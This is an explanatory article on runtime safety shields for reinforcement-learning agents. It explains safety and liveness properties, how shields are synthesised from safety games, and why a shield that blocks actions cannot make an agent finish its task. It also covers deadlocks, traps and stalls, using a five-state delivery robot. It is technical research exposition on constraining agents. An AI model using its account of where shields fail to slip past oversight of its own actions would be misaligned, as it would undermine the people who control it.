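# Why safety shields cannot make an agent finish its task: safety, liveness and the gap between them

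## What does a shield do, and what are safety and liveness?

Shielding is a technique for keeping an autonomous agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, away from outcomes its designers have ruled out. The shield is separate software that sits between the agent and its environment. Engineers compute it from a formal specification of what must not happen and a model of how the environment behaves. At run time, it restricts or replaces the agent's actions wherever they could lead to a violation. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed the idea in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware designs too complex to verify outright. Their running example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The shield leaves the controller's output unchanged unless it would turn both lights green, in which case the shield substitutes a safe output. Alshiekh, Bloem and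 colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, where a program learns what to do by trial and error, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

A standard shield comes with a proof that the forbidden outcome never occurs, but no comparable proof that the agent finishes its task. A delivery robot that never leaves its dock collides with nothing, so the shield has nothing to correct, even though the robot delivers no parcels. Computer scientists have separated these two kinds of requirement since Leslie Lamport's work on concurrent programs in 1977. "Never collide" is a safety property, and "keep delivering" is a liveness property. Shields have mostly dealt with safety. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Follow the STARs* that shields for already trained agents had left liveness largely unaddressed.

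### Agent, environment and reward

Reinforcement learning proceeds in discrete steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly at random, and the agent receives a numerical reward. This loop is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

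A policy is a rule for picking actions. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of all future rewards, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nothing in this loop rules out harm. The agent has to try an action to learn what it does, and a policy that earns a good reward may still occasionally take a disastrous step. In the grid world with lava in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

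A delivery robot with five states is enough to show both what a shield achieves and what it leaves open.

| State | Actions and where they lead |
|---|---|
| Dock | wait → Dock; go → Corridor |
| Corridor | advance → Goal; back → Dock; turn → Alcove; push → Crash |
| Goal | return → Dock |
| Alcove | wait → Alcove |
| Crash | none |

The robot picks up a parcel at Dock, hands it over at Goal and returns for the next one. It can enter Alcove, a niche off the corridor, but cannot leave it. Every action has one certain outcome. We don't need to specify the reward yet, because computing the shield doesn't require it.

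### Traces, and a notation for requirements on them

One run of the robot produces a trace, an infinite sequence of states and actions such as Dock, go, Corridor, advance, Goal, return, Dock and so on. A prefix is a finite beginning of a trace. Some runs stop, as the robot's do after Crash. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) extends such runs by repeating the last state forever, so that every trace is infinite.

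A requirement, or property, is then simply a set of traces: the ones that meet it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) provides a compact way to write such sets down. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬):

- X p: p holds at the next position of the trace.
- G p: p holds now and at every later position ("globally").
- F p: p holds now or at some later position ("eventually").
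- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every position before it ("until").

The operators can be combined. In a water-tank example by Alshiekh and colleagues, the formula G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) means that whenever a valve goes from open to closed, it stays closed for two more seconds.

The combination GF matters most for the robot. F Goal alone requires only one visit to Goal, so a single delivery satisfies it permanently. GF Goal requires F Goal to be true at every position of the trace. Another visit must therefore always lie ahead, so the robot has to visit Goal infinitely often. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a Büchi objective.

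The owner of the robot wants two things: G ¬Crash (never crash) and GF Goal (never stop delivering).

### Safety and liveness

The first of these is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider's definition, for a property P, runs as follows:

*P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix α such that no infinite continuation of α lies in P.*

So every violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. For G ¬Crash, the shortest bad prefix ends with the first Crash. A violation can also come from a sequence of states that are each harmless on their own. The valve rule is also a safety property, and its shortest bad prefix is open, closed, open.

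GF Goal behaves in the opposite way:

*P is a liveness property if every finite prefix α has some infinite continuation that lies in P.*

Here no prefix makes the property impossible to satisfy. Even after waiting at Dock for a million steps, the robot could still start delivering and continue forever. Alpern and Schneider's examples of liveness include a program terminating and every request eventually being answered. They also point out that the bad thing in a safety property must happen at an identifiable point, while the good thing in a liveness property may be spread over infinitely many events, as endless delivery is.

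In the definition of liveness, the continuation may be any sequence, including one that the robot's map makes impossible. Once the robot has entered Alcove, it can never reach Goal again, but the definition still allows the sequence Alcove, Goal, Goal, Goal, …, so GF Goal counts as a liveness property. The classification depends only on the requirement, not on whether the map lets the robot meet it from its current position.

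Most things that people want from a machine are neither pure safety nor pure liveness properties. For example, the owner wants both G ¬Crash and GF Goal. This combination is not a safety property, because a robot that waits forever violates it without ever producing a fatal prefix. It is not a liveness property either, because no continuation of a prefix that contains Crash can satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

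Their proof uses topology (safety properties are the closed sets of a certain space of traces, and liveness properties are the dense ones), but the argument can be stated without it. For any property P, let S be the set of traces whose every prefix has some continuation in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with all traces outside S. Both sets contain P, and every other trace in L is outside S, so the intersection of S and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

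For the robot, S is G ¬Crash, since any crash-free prefix could in principle be followed by endless deliveries. L is "GF Goal or F Crash", which is slightly weaker than GF Goal. The split is not unique, because intersecting G ¬Crash with either L or GF Goal gives the owner's wish. The only property that is both safety and liveness is the set of all traces, which excludes nothing.

Safety and liveness also need different proofs. A proof of safety uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A proof of liveness needs a measure of progress, such as the number of steps left to the goal, that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever. Building a safety shield in effect means computing the largest possible invariant and forbidding every action that might break it.

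### How engineers build a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues turn the safety specification into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace one step at a time and moves between its own states, each marked safe or unsafe. A trace satisfies the specification if the automaton never leaves its safe states. "Never Crash" needs only two states, one for "no crash so far" and one for "crashed". The valve rule needs more because the automaton must count the seconds since the last switch.

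The second ingredient is an abstract model of the environment. It can be much coarser than the real environment and leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must allow every behaviour the real environment can show. If water can flow into the tank at any rate between 1 and 2 litres per second, the model must allow that whole range. The shield's guarantee holds only as long as the model meets this condition. If the environment does something the model excludes, the construction treats the specification as no longer binding.

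The product is a single graph that pairs each state of the automaton with each state of the model, so it records both where the system is and its status under the specification. In the tank example, the product has 602 states. For the robot, the map already shows whether a crash has occurred, so only five pairs can arise and the product looks just like the table above.

The engineers then solve a safety game on this graph. One player represents the agent and picks actions, while the other represents the environment and picks the worst outcome for the agent that the model allows. The agent player wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the agent player can guarantee this, whatever the environment player does. Every winning region is defined for a particular objective, and W refers only to the one for safety.

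*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a backward search. The search first labels the unsafe states dangerous. It then adds every state in which each available action could lead directly to a dangerous state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form W. In the paper's example, a drone flies between buildings in a wind that can push it off course. From one cell, both available moves, north and east, may end in a wall, so the cell is dangerous even though the drone has not hit anything. Further rounds add cells from which the wind can force a collision in two steps, then in three. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

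With W in hand, the shield is a single rule. In state s it permits the set

{a : every possible successor of s under a lies in W}.

The tank example shows how early a shield must intervene under this rule. The tank holds 100 litres and must not fill up. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres at 2 litres per second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

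A shield can apply the rule before the agent chooses an action, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or after, by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives a way to convert each kind of shield into the other, and the choice between them does not affect which runs are possible.

This construction gives three guarantees. The first is safety, meaning that a system that starts in W and takes only permitted actions stays in W, however the agent chooses among them. Second, the agent always has a permitted action, because every state in W has, by definition, at least one action that keeps the system in W. Third, the shield interferes as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action it blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed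 so far, in which that action would leave a real chance of violation no matter what the agent did later. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, states the same fact in terms of games. If the agent's side can win a safety game, the game has exactly one maximally permissive winning strategy. This strategy allows every behaviour that any winning strategy could allow, and it needs no memory of the past.

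These guarantees concern absolute safety. Where a specification tolerates some probability of harm, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can in general be both safe and maximally permissive. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two states, each with a risky and a harmless action, and the overall probability of disaster must not exceed one half. A policy that takes the risky action in only one state stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both makes disaster certain. At run time the shield has information only about the state the agent reached, not about what the agent would have done in the other. To be safe, it must therefore always block one of the risky actions, which also rules out a policy that was within the limit. The delivery robot example involves no chance, so the absolute guarantees apply to it.

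### The robot behind its shield

The backward search on the robot's map is short. It starts with Crash as the only dangerous state. Corridor has an action that leads there, push, but it also has three that do not, so Corridor stays out of the dangerous set. No action in Dock, Goal or Alcove leads to Crash at all. The search ends after one round with

W = {Dock, Corridor, Goal, Alcove}.

The shield therefore permits the robot to wait or go at Dock; to advance, go back or turn in Corridor; to return at Goal; and to wait in Alcove. It removes only one action from the whole map, push, and G ¬Crash now holds for any policy, even a random one.

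The second half of the owner's wish is no better off than before. Since the shield is maximally permissive, it allows every crash-free run, and many of those contain no deliveries. The difference between what the shield guarantees and what the owner wants is the liveness gap. Suppose that the robot has made its first delivery and has just come back to Dock. The shield permits each of these runs from there, and none of them contains a second delivery:

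- The robot picks wait at Dock, and picks it again at every later step.
- It goes into Corridor, picks back, and shuttles between Dock and Corridor without end. Goal is one action away on every trip.
- It goes into Corridor, turns into Alcove and waits. Waiting is the only action there, so no later choice can bring the robot to Goal.

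## Why can blocking actions not enforce liveness?

Suppose the owner wants the shield to enforce GF Goal as well as G ¬Crash. To keep the robot from waiting at Dock forever, the shield would have to block wait at some step. But at every step the robot could wait once more and still make endless deliveries afterwards, so there is no particular step at which blocking becomes necessary. Researchers have drawn three arguments from this difficulty, which rest on different premises about what a shield is and when it may act. Most ways of adding progress to a shield give up one of those premises.

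### No prefix shows the violation

Könighofer, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) gave the shortest argument in the introduction to their journal article *Shield Synthesis*, which has the same title as the 2015 paper. Their shield must keep the specification satisfied, and it may deviate from the system's output only when necessary and as rarely as possible. They include the second requirement because the system may have other useful properties that are not in the specification, and needless corrections could destroy them.

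If the specification is a liveness property, no finite prefix violates it, since the good thing may still happen later. A shield that deviates only when necessary therefore delays its correction as long as possible. Because it can always delay by one more step, in practice it never corrects anything.

In the traffic-light example, the article's shield enforces two rules: the lights are never both green, and both must be red for a moment before the green light passes from one road to the other. A controller that shows red to both roads forever obeys both rules. If the town adds a third rule, that each road must get a green light infinitely often, the controller can still satisfy it after an hour or even a year of red in both directions. The shield therefore never has to correct the controller, even if the lights stay red forever and the cars never move.

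The argument has two premises. The first is minimal interference, which lets a shield change an action only when the specification would otherwise be violated. The second is that no finite prefix settles whether the property holds. This is true of the property alone, but someone with the map can work out in advance that no delivery follows a turn into Alcove. A shield could therefore block turn without violating minimal interference. So the detection argument doesn't apply to traps, but it does apply to waiting at Dock and to shuttling between Dock and Corridor, where Goal stays reachable at every step.

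Könighofer and colleagues accepted the argument and designed their extended shields to preserve liveness in systems that already have it, rather than to enforce it.

### No shield allows the most

A shield could step in at some reasonable point before the last possible moment, but for liveness, no choice of that point leaves the agent as much freedom as possible.

The explanation depends on the definition of a maximally permissive strategy. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines a strategy as a function that assigns a set of permitted actions to every history, meaning every finite sequence of states. A strategy is winning if it always permits at least one action and every run it allows meets the objective. One strategy subsumes another if it allows every run that the other allows. A winning strategy is maximally permissive if it subsumes all winning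 strategies. Where such a strategy exists, it yields the shield with minimal interference, because it blocks an action exactly when allowing it would make the guarantee impossible.

Let σₙ be the robot's strategy "wait n times at Dock, then go, advance and return, and repeat". Under σₙ the robot visits Goal every n + 3 steps, so σₙ is winning for every n.

Suppose that some winning strategy τ subsumes all of them, and that the robot has just arrived at Dock. Since τ allows the run of σ₁, it permits a first wait. Since it allows the run of σ₂, it permits a second wait after the first, and so on for every σₙ. The robot can therefore wait forever while following τ, in which case it never delivers. This contradicts the assumption that τ is winning, so no maximally permissive winning strategy exists.

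A shield permits or blocks actions one step at a time. If it permits every prefix of an infinite run, it never blocks the run, so it permits the whole run. The set of runs a shield allows is therefore always a safety property, because every run outside the set contains a first forbidden action that no continuation can undo. To guarantee endless deliveries, a shield must enforce a safety property stricter than the owner's requirement, such as "never go more than 13 steps without a visit to Goal". A limit of 14 steps would also guarantee deliveries and would allow more runs, and the same is true of each further increase, so there is no loosest limit. By contrast, G ¬Crash is already a safety property, so a shield can enforce it exactly.

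Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) proved in *Permissive strategies* that the robot is not a special case. They studied parity games, in which two players move on a finite graph and each state has a number. The agent's side wins an infinite play if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. If Goal has the number 0 and all other states have 1, this is the objective GF Goal. Other numberings, sometimes on a larger graph, can express every omega-regular property, meaning every property of infinite traces that a finite automaton can express.

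Safety games are a special case of parity games, and they have a maximally permissive winning strategy. Bernet and colleagues also proved the converse, that any parity game with such a strategy is essentially a safety game. One can relabel its states as allowed and forbidden so that the same strategy is the "stay in the winning region" strategy of the relabeled game.

Their proof generalizes the argument about waiting. Take the winning region for the objective in question. For GF Goal on the robot's map, this is {Dock, Corridor, Goal}, because the robot can keep delivering from any of these states but not from Alcove or Crash. There are two cases:

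- Every infinite path inside the region meets the objective. Then staying inside is enough to win, and the game is a safety game.
- Some infinite path P inside the region fails the objective. Pick any winning strategy σ. For each finite prefix u of P, define a strategy that follows u as long as the play does and then switches to σ. This new strategy also wins, because u never leaves the winning region, and a detour of finite length has no effect on which states occur infinitely often. A maximally permissive strategy would have to allow all of these detours, and therefore every prefix of P. By the step-by-step premise it would then allow P itself, which loses.

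On the robot's map, waiting at Dock forever is one such path P, and the finite waits are its prefixes.

Researchers have responded by requiring less than maximal permissiveness. Bernet and colleagues call a strategy permissive if it allows every run that some memoryless winning strategy allows, where "memoryless" means that the permitted actions depend only on the current state. They proved that every parity game has a permissive strategy with finite memory. This requirement is weak for the robot. A memoryless strategy that permits wait at Dock permits it on every visit, so the robot could wait there forever, and the action back in Corridor could likewise be repeated forever. The only memoryless winning strategy is therefore go, advance, return, so a strategy that forces the robot through this cycle without a pause counts as permissive.

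*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead scores each strategy by the average number or weight of the moves it blocks. The paper proves that computing a most permissive winning strategy by this score is in both NP and coNP, which means roughly that yes and no answers both have short proofs. But two strategies can have the same score even if each allows runs that the other forbids. The designer can find a strategy with the best score, but this doesn't restore the guarantee that the shield blocks only what every correct shield must block.

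Cano Córdoba reaches the same obstacle by comparing how shields treat particular agents. A shield interferes with an agent at a given history if it blocks or replaces an action the agent would take there. It is minimally correct if it enforces the specification and, for every agent, interferes only where every other correct shield would too. Such a shield never interferes with an agent that satisfies the specification on its own. If the agent's side can win a safety game, the shield built from the maximally permissive strategy is minimally correct.

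The thesis then gives a specification that has no minimally correct shield. There are two actions, a and b, and the agent has to play a at least once. If the agent keeps playing b, a correct shield must replace b with a at some step k. An agent that plays b through step k and a from then on would satisfy the specification without help, but the shield still interferes with it at step k, so the shield is not minimally correct. In the robot's case, whatever limit the designers put on waiting, the shield will also overrule a robot that would have left by itself one step later.

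### Where the safety proof breaks

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their safety shields are correct and interfere minimally. We can find exactly where both proofs fail for GF Goal by trying to repeat them with its winning region in place of the safety region W.

The first problem is in the correctness proof, which relies on every run that stays in W satisfying the specification. This holds in a safety game, but here a run can stay in {Dock, Corridor, Goal} forever without visiting Goal. A shield built this way would block push and turn and permit everything else, including waiting forever.

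The proof of minimal interference has to show that the shield had no choice about any action it blocked. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose the shield blocks an action a after some history.
2. Construct an environment in which every next event that the model allows is equally likely. Any finite sequence of events that the model allows then has a positive probability, provided the agent takes the matching actions.
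3. The shield blocks a only if the environment player in the game could force a violation after a.
4. Because the specification is a safety property, this violation occurs in finite time.
5. A violation in finite time has a positive probability in the constructed environment, whatever the agent does after a. So the shield had to block a.

The fourth step fails for liveness. In a variant of the robot's map, turn leads to a lobby instead of Alcove, and in the lobby the robot can only wait by a door. At each step, the model allows the door either to open and let the robot through to Goal or to stay shut. The environment player can keep the door shut forever, so the lobby is outside the winning region for GF Goal, and the shield blocks turn. In the constructed environment, however, the door opens with probability 1/2 at every step. The chance that it is still shut after n steps is 1/2ⁿ, so every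 finite part of the violation has positive probability. But the whole violation requires the door to stay shut forever, which has probability 0, so the fifth step no longer follows.

Choosing a different environment would fix the argument in this case. The model also allows a door that never opens, and the robot is certain to fail behind that door. Blocking turn is therefore justified, although the original proof doesn't show why.

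By the standard of the proof, the shield may block wait at Dock only if, in some environment consistent with the model, a violation is possible after the wait no matter what the robot does next. No such environment exists on the robot's map, because after any wait the robot can still go, advance, return and keep delivering with certainty. For the same reason, the shield may not block back in Corridor. Minimal interference therefore never allows the shield to block wait, although correctness requires it to do so at some point.

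### What a shield can enforce by taking over

A liveness shield is still possible. Ehlers (2019), in the lecture slides *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, defines shields for any specification. Such a shield receives the states so far and the agent's proposed action, and returns the action to be executed. The only hard requirement is that every resulting trace satisfies the specification. Returning the agent's own action as often as possible is a soft requirement. Ehlers calls a shield a controller that enforces a specification, and concludes that building one is as hard as building a controller.

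If any controller can achieve the goal, such a shield exists. Cano Córdoba's construction starts from any agent that satisfies the specification. The shield lets an action through if that agent might have taken it in the same situation, and otherwise substitutes that agent's choice. For the robot, we can use the agent that always goes, advances and returns. The shielded robot then delivers every three steps, whatever its trained policy proposes.

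The trained policy then no longer has any influence. It may have learned to wait at Dock for a good reason, such as a low battery, but the shield sends the robot out anyway. Cano Córdoba also describes the opposite extreme, a transparent shield that passes on every action and therefore guarantees nothing that the agent didn't already guarantee. The difficulty is therefore in combining liveness with minimal interference.

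Between these extremes, Ehlers sketches a shield with a limited allowance for deviations. The designers first compute a winning strategy for the liveness goal and the set of states from which the goal is achievable. They also choose a starting value n for a counter. At run time the shield follows four rules:

- Whenever the agent's choice differs from the winning strategy's choice, the counter drops by one.
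- If the agent's choice could lead to a state from which the goal is no longer achievable, the shield replaces it at once.
- When the counter stands at zero, the shield imposes the winning strategy's choices.
- When the system reaches the goal, the counter returns to n.

Suppose n is 3 and the winning strategy is again go, advance, return. The robot may wait at Dock three times. The shield then makes it go and advance, and the robot gets its three deviations back at Goal. A trip from Corridor back to Dock also uses one deviation. If the robot tries to turn into Alcove, the shield stops it immediately, even if it has all three deviations left.

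This shield guarantees GF Goal and usually leaves the agent some freedom. But the specification gives no reason to choose n = 3, and a shield with n = 4 would allow everything this one allows and more. The designers in effect set a deadline that the owner never asked for. Ehlers extends the method to all omega-regular specifications by replacing the single counter with several.

A less demanding option, often sufficient according to the slides, is to shield against the "safety hull" of a specification. This is the set S from Alpern and Schneider's decomposition, which for the owner's combined wish is just G ¬Crash. The result is an ordinary safety shield, which leaves deliveries entirely to the agent.

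Anand and colleagues say both obstacles make liveness shielding hard: liveness properties are poorly suited to permissive strategies, and they can be observed only in the infinite limit, while a shield at run time has access only to a finite prefix. Their method uses strategy templates, which can require a robot that keeps returning to Dock to keep choosing go, without specifying when.

### Safety with a probability bound

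Some safety requirements are incompatible with maximal permissiveness, as the theorem by Heck and colleagues shows. The theorem concerns requirements that the probability of ever reaching a bad state be at most ν. For ν = 0, the classical shield is both safe and maximally permissive. But for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states and no cycles for which no shield is both.

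The earlier counterexample, with two chance outcomes and a risky action after each, covers ν = 0.5. Adding a chance step at the start extends it to other thresholds. For ν = 0.1, this step leads straight to disaster with probability 0.05, to the counterexample with probability 0.1, and to safety otherwise. The total risk is then 0.05 plus 0.1 times the risk within the counterexample. This total is at most 0.1 exactly when the risk within the counterexample is at most 0.5, so the same proof applies.

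A single run cannot show whether a policy respects a bound on probability, because a run can end in disaster even if the policy respects the bound, or end well even if it doesn't. In classical safety, by contrast, a finite prefix of one run is enough to prove a violation. The difficulty with probability bounds does not depend on infinite time, since every run of the counterexample ends after a few steps.

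Still, designers have better options in the probabilistic case than with liveness. Heck and colleagues define a saturated shield as a safe shield that would become unsafe if it allowed any more policies. They prove, using the axiom of choice for the general case, that every MDP has one for any threshold that some policy can meet. There are usually many. In the example with ν = 0.5, a shield can allow the risky action with probability up to p in one state and up to 1 − p in the other. Every value of p between 0 and 1 gives a saturated shield, and none of these shields is better than all the others.

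Any shield that guarantees the robot's deliveries can be made more permissive and still guarantee them. Such a shield must block wait after some number n of waits in a row, because otherwise the robot could wait forever. Suppose we change it to permit one more wait, then force go, and then continue as the original would have after n waits and a go. The changed shield still guarantees deliveries, and it allows every run that the original allowed, plus at least one more.

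## In what ways can a safe agent get stuck?

Engineers use the word "deadlock" for several different failures. Alshiekh and colleagues use it for a shield that has no permitted action left. The robotics paper *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) uses it for a robot that gets caught in front of obstacles and stops following its intended path. These failures have different causes, and a safety shield's correctness proof rules out only the first.

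Here, a deadlock is a state in which the shield permits no action. A trap is a set of safe states from which no path leads to the goal. An agent stalls if it stays in one safe state while the goal is still reachable, and loops if it cycles among several such states. The agent's own choices can cause a loop, as when the robot keeps choosing "back" in Corridor. A shield can also cause one by substituting other actions for those it blocks, even if the agent never chose to go back.

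### No permitted action

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a correct shield cannot deadlock. By construction, every state in W has at least one action whose possible successors all lie in W. The system starts in W, so the shield permits at least one action. Every permitted action leads to another state in W, whatever the environment does within the model, so by induction the shield always permits at least one action.

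A shield that looks only one step ahead could deadlock. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car is heading for a cliff. Such a shield would let the car speed up until braking could no longer save it, and would then have to block every action.

The proof assumes that the environment stays within the model, that the shield has access to the current state, that the engineers have actually computed W, and that one shield enforces the whole specification. If any of these assumptions fails, deadlocks become possible again.

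If the environment does something the model excludes, the outcome depends on the shield's design. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the specification is then no longer binding, so the shield permits every action. This shield doesn't deadlock, but it no longer protects anything. Once water has risen faster than the model allows, for example, the shield lets the agent open the valve on a full tank. Other shields do deadlock. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives a mine-pump example in which an event that the model excludes makes two rules require opposite actions.

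A shield can also run out of safe actions because it doesn't know which state the system is in. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents that move on a grid without communicating, each seeing only the cells around it. Each agent's shield can permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with what the agent has observed, and sometimes there are none. Yang and Yoshida tested three agents that chose at random among their permitted actions on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles. When the agents could see one cell in each direction, the more permissive of two shields ran out of safe actions in 41% of runs. When they could see two cells, it ran out in 2%. No agents collided in either case. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) relies on an explicit "no stuck" assumption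 for one of its safety results, and gives an example in which a shielded controller is certain to get stuck.

W is hard to compute when states and actions are continuous, as they are for most real robots, because there is no finite list of states to search. A shield can still check each proposed action against a set of rules and ask a solver for a safe alternative, but there may be no action that satisfies every rule. Suppose a small robot has to stay at least 10 cm from every wall and move at least 20 cm in each step. In an open hall it can obey both rules. In a passage 30 cm wide with a dead end, it may be able to move only 10 cm in any direction before getting too close to a wall, so every action breaks one of the rules.

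Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for this problem before deployment. Let φ(a, o, h) mean that action a obeys the rules, given the current observation o and the shield's memory h of earlier steps. The rules are satisfiable if at least one combination of a, o and h obeys them. They are realizable if

for every o and every h, there is an action a such that φ(a, o, h) holds.

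The robot's two distance rules are satisfiable but not realizable. For discrete systems, computing W shows whether a set of rules is realizable. For continuous systems, no procedure can decide this for every set of rules that refer to earlier values. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the rules to a class for which realizability is decidable. In this class, the current state and action determine the next value of every variable that matters for safety, as they do for a robot with known dynamics.

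In their tests, the shield combined rules against collisions with a rule against repeating recent actions in the same place. It divided the possible actions into cells and blocked any action in a cell the robot had recently used there. With coarse cells and a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With much finer cells and the same memory, it never ran out during the tests, but the realizability check found that it still could, in situations that the 500 episodes had not reached.

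Deadlocks can also arise when engineers build several shields separately and run them together. Each shield may always permit at least one action, yet there may be no action that they all permit. For example, a drone in a narrowing canyon might have one shield for each wall. When the drone is close to both walls, one shield permits only moves east and the other permits only moves west. A single shield for both walls would have kept the drone out of the narrow part.

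Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, call two shields compatible only if they share a permitted action in every state. Their theorem that the combined shield is safe applies only if the combination exists. In their main example, cars drive in a line, and each is supposed to have its own shield to keep it from hitting the car ahead. Most of these individual shields don't exist, so the problem arises before there is anything to combine. No shield for one car alone can guarantee safety, because a car hit from behind is damaged and comes to a standstill it cannot control, and can then no longer avoid colliding with the car in front.

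The researchers solve the problem by computing each shield on the assumption that the car behind keeps its distance, which that car's own shield guarantees. They build the shields from the back of the line to the front so that no guarantee depends on itself. A shield for a single car took 6.5 seconds to compute and could be reused for every controlled car in a line of ten. A joint shield for three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours.

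Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the no-deadlock argument to environments whose transition probabilities are known only within certain ranges. The specification tolerates a small probability of violation, and the shield keeps track of a risk budget, the probability of violation that the agent may still incur. A situation consists of the current state and the contents of the shield's memory, including this budget. In each situation, the shield permits certain probability distributions over actions. It is non-blocking if it meets two conditions:

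- It permits at least one distribution in the initial situation.
- If it permits any distribution in a situation, then none of the permitted ones has a positive probability of leading to a situation where it permits nothing, whichever probabilities within the ranges are the true ones.

The paper proves that every non-blocking shield is realizable, which here means that after any permitted behaviour, the agent can continue in a way the shield will always permit. The proof is again by induction, this time using the situations in which the shield permits at least one action in place of W.

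The shield in the paper avoids running out of actions by how it handles the budget. Each state has a number β, an upper bound on the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as possible from there. When the agent acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each of these budgets must be at least that state's β, and their average, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, must not exceed the current budget. The agent can always meet both conditions. By the definition of β, some action has a worst-case average β over the next states that is no larger than the current state's β, and so no larger than the current budget. The agent can take that action and give each next state a budget of exactly its β.

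The probability ranges come from sampled data, and with too few samples they may be so wide that no shield can meet the required level of safety. This happened in one of the paper's Pacman environments. Engineers discover this problem before deployment, but they have no such safeguard with a shield based on simple estimates of the probabilities. In the experiments, those shields often missed the safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate.

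### Traps

In the delivery-robot example, Alcove is part of W because the robot can wait there forever without crashing. States where the robot has a flat battery or a wheel in a ditch are also part of W, unless the specification counts them as unsafe.

Falling into a trap is irreversible, and it happens easily. Suppose the robot chooses at random, with equal probability, among the actions its shield permits. In Corridor it is as likely to turn into Alcove as to advance to Goal, and going back to Dock only postpones the choice. The robot therefore makes a first delivery with probability 1/2, a second with probability 1/4, and so on. On average it makes

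1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

delivery before it ends up in Alcove, which happens with probability 1. It never crashes, so a log of safety violations would contain no sign of trouble.

Once the robot is in Alcove, neither a better policy nor a different shield can help. A shield can prevent the trap only by blocking the turn action in Corridor, which G ¬Crash does not require.

### Stalls

An agent can stall wherever it has a permitted action that keeps it in the same safe state, such as the robot's wait at Dock or showing red to both roads in the traffic-light example. Many safety specifications only list things that must not happen, and an agent that does nothing usually avoids them all.

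The water tank is different because its specification also requires that the tank never run dry. Up to 1 litre per second can flow out while the valve is closed. If people draw water at that rate from a tank holding 93 litres, the agent can leave the valve closed for about a minute and a half before the shield has to open it. The shield then keeps the valve open until the level reaches at least 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, which could drain 3 litres.

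Inaction violates this specification only because an outside process pushes the tank towards an unsafe state. If nobody draws any water, the level doesn't fall and the shield lets the valve stay closed forever. Even when the shield forces an action, it does so to keep the agent safe, not to complete the task. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield in the Atari game Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to rescue divers. The shield makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out. It also stops the submarine from surfacing when it has plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. But the submarine can obey both rules without ever picking up a diver, by surfacing only when its oxygen is low.

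A stall can also be the shield's fault, if the shield blocks more than it has to. Yang and Yoshida compared their more permissive shield with a cautious one, which often leaves an agent no choice but to stay where it is. They ran both on a 4×4 grid with two agents that chose at random and could see two cells in each direction:

| Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the shield ran out of actions | Runs in which both agents reached their targets |
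|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| More permissive | 0% | 0% | 93% |

The two shields did equally well by the usual measures of safety. Training didn't make up for the cautious shield's effect on the agents. In a separate test on a 3×3 grid, trained agents behind that shield did only slightly better than random ones. A maximally permissive shield wouldn't cause this kind of stall, but an agent behind it could still choose to stand still.

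### Loops that the shield causes

Suppose the robot follows a fixed policy that chooses go at Dock, push in Corridor and return at Goal. Without a shield, it crashes on its first trip. With a shield that replaces forbidden actions, the result depends entirely on the replacement for push:

- If the shield substitutes back, the robot returns to Dock, chooses go again, and cycles between Dock and Corridor forever.
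- If the shield substitutes advance, the robot reaches Goal and makes a delivery every three steps.
- If the shield substitutes turn, the robot enters Alcove on its first trip and never leaves.

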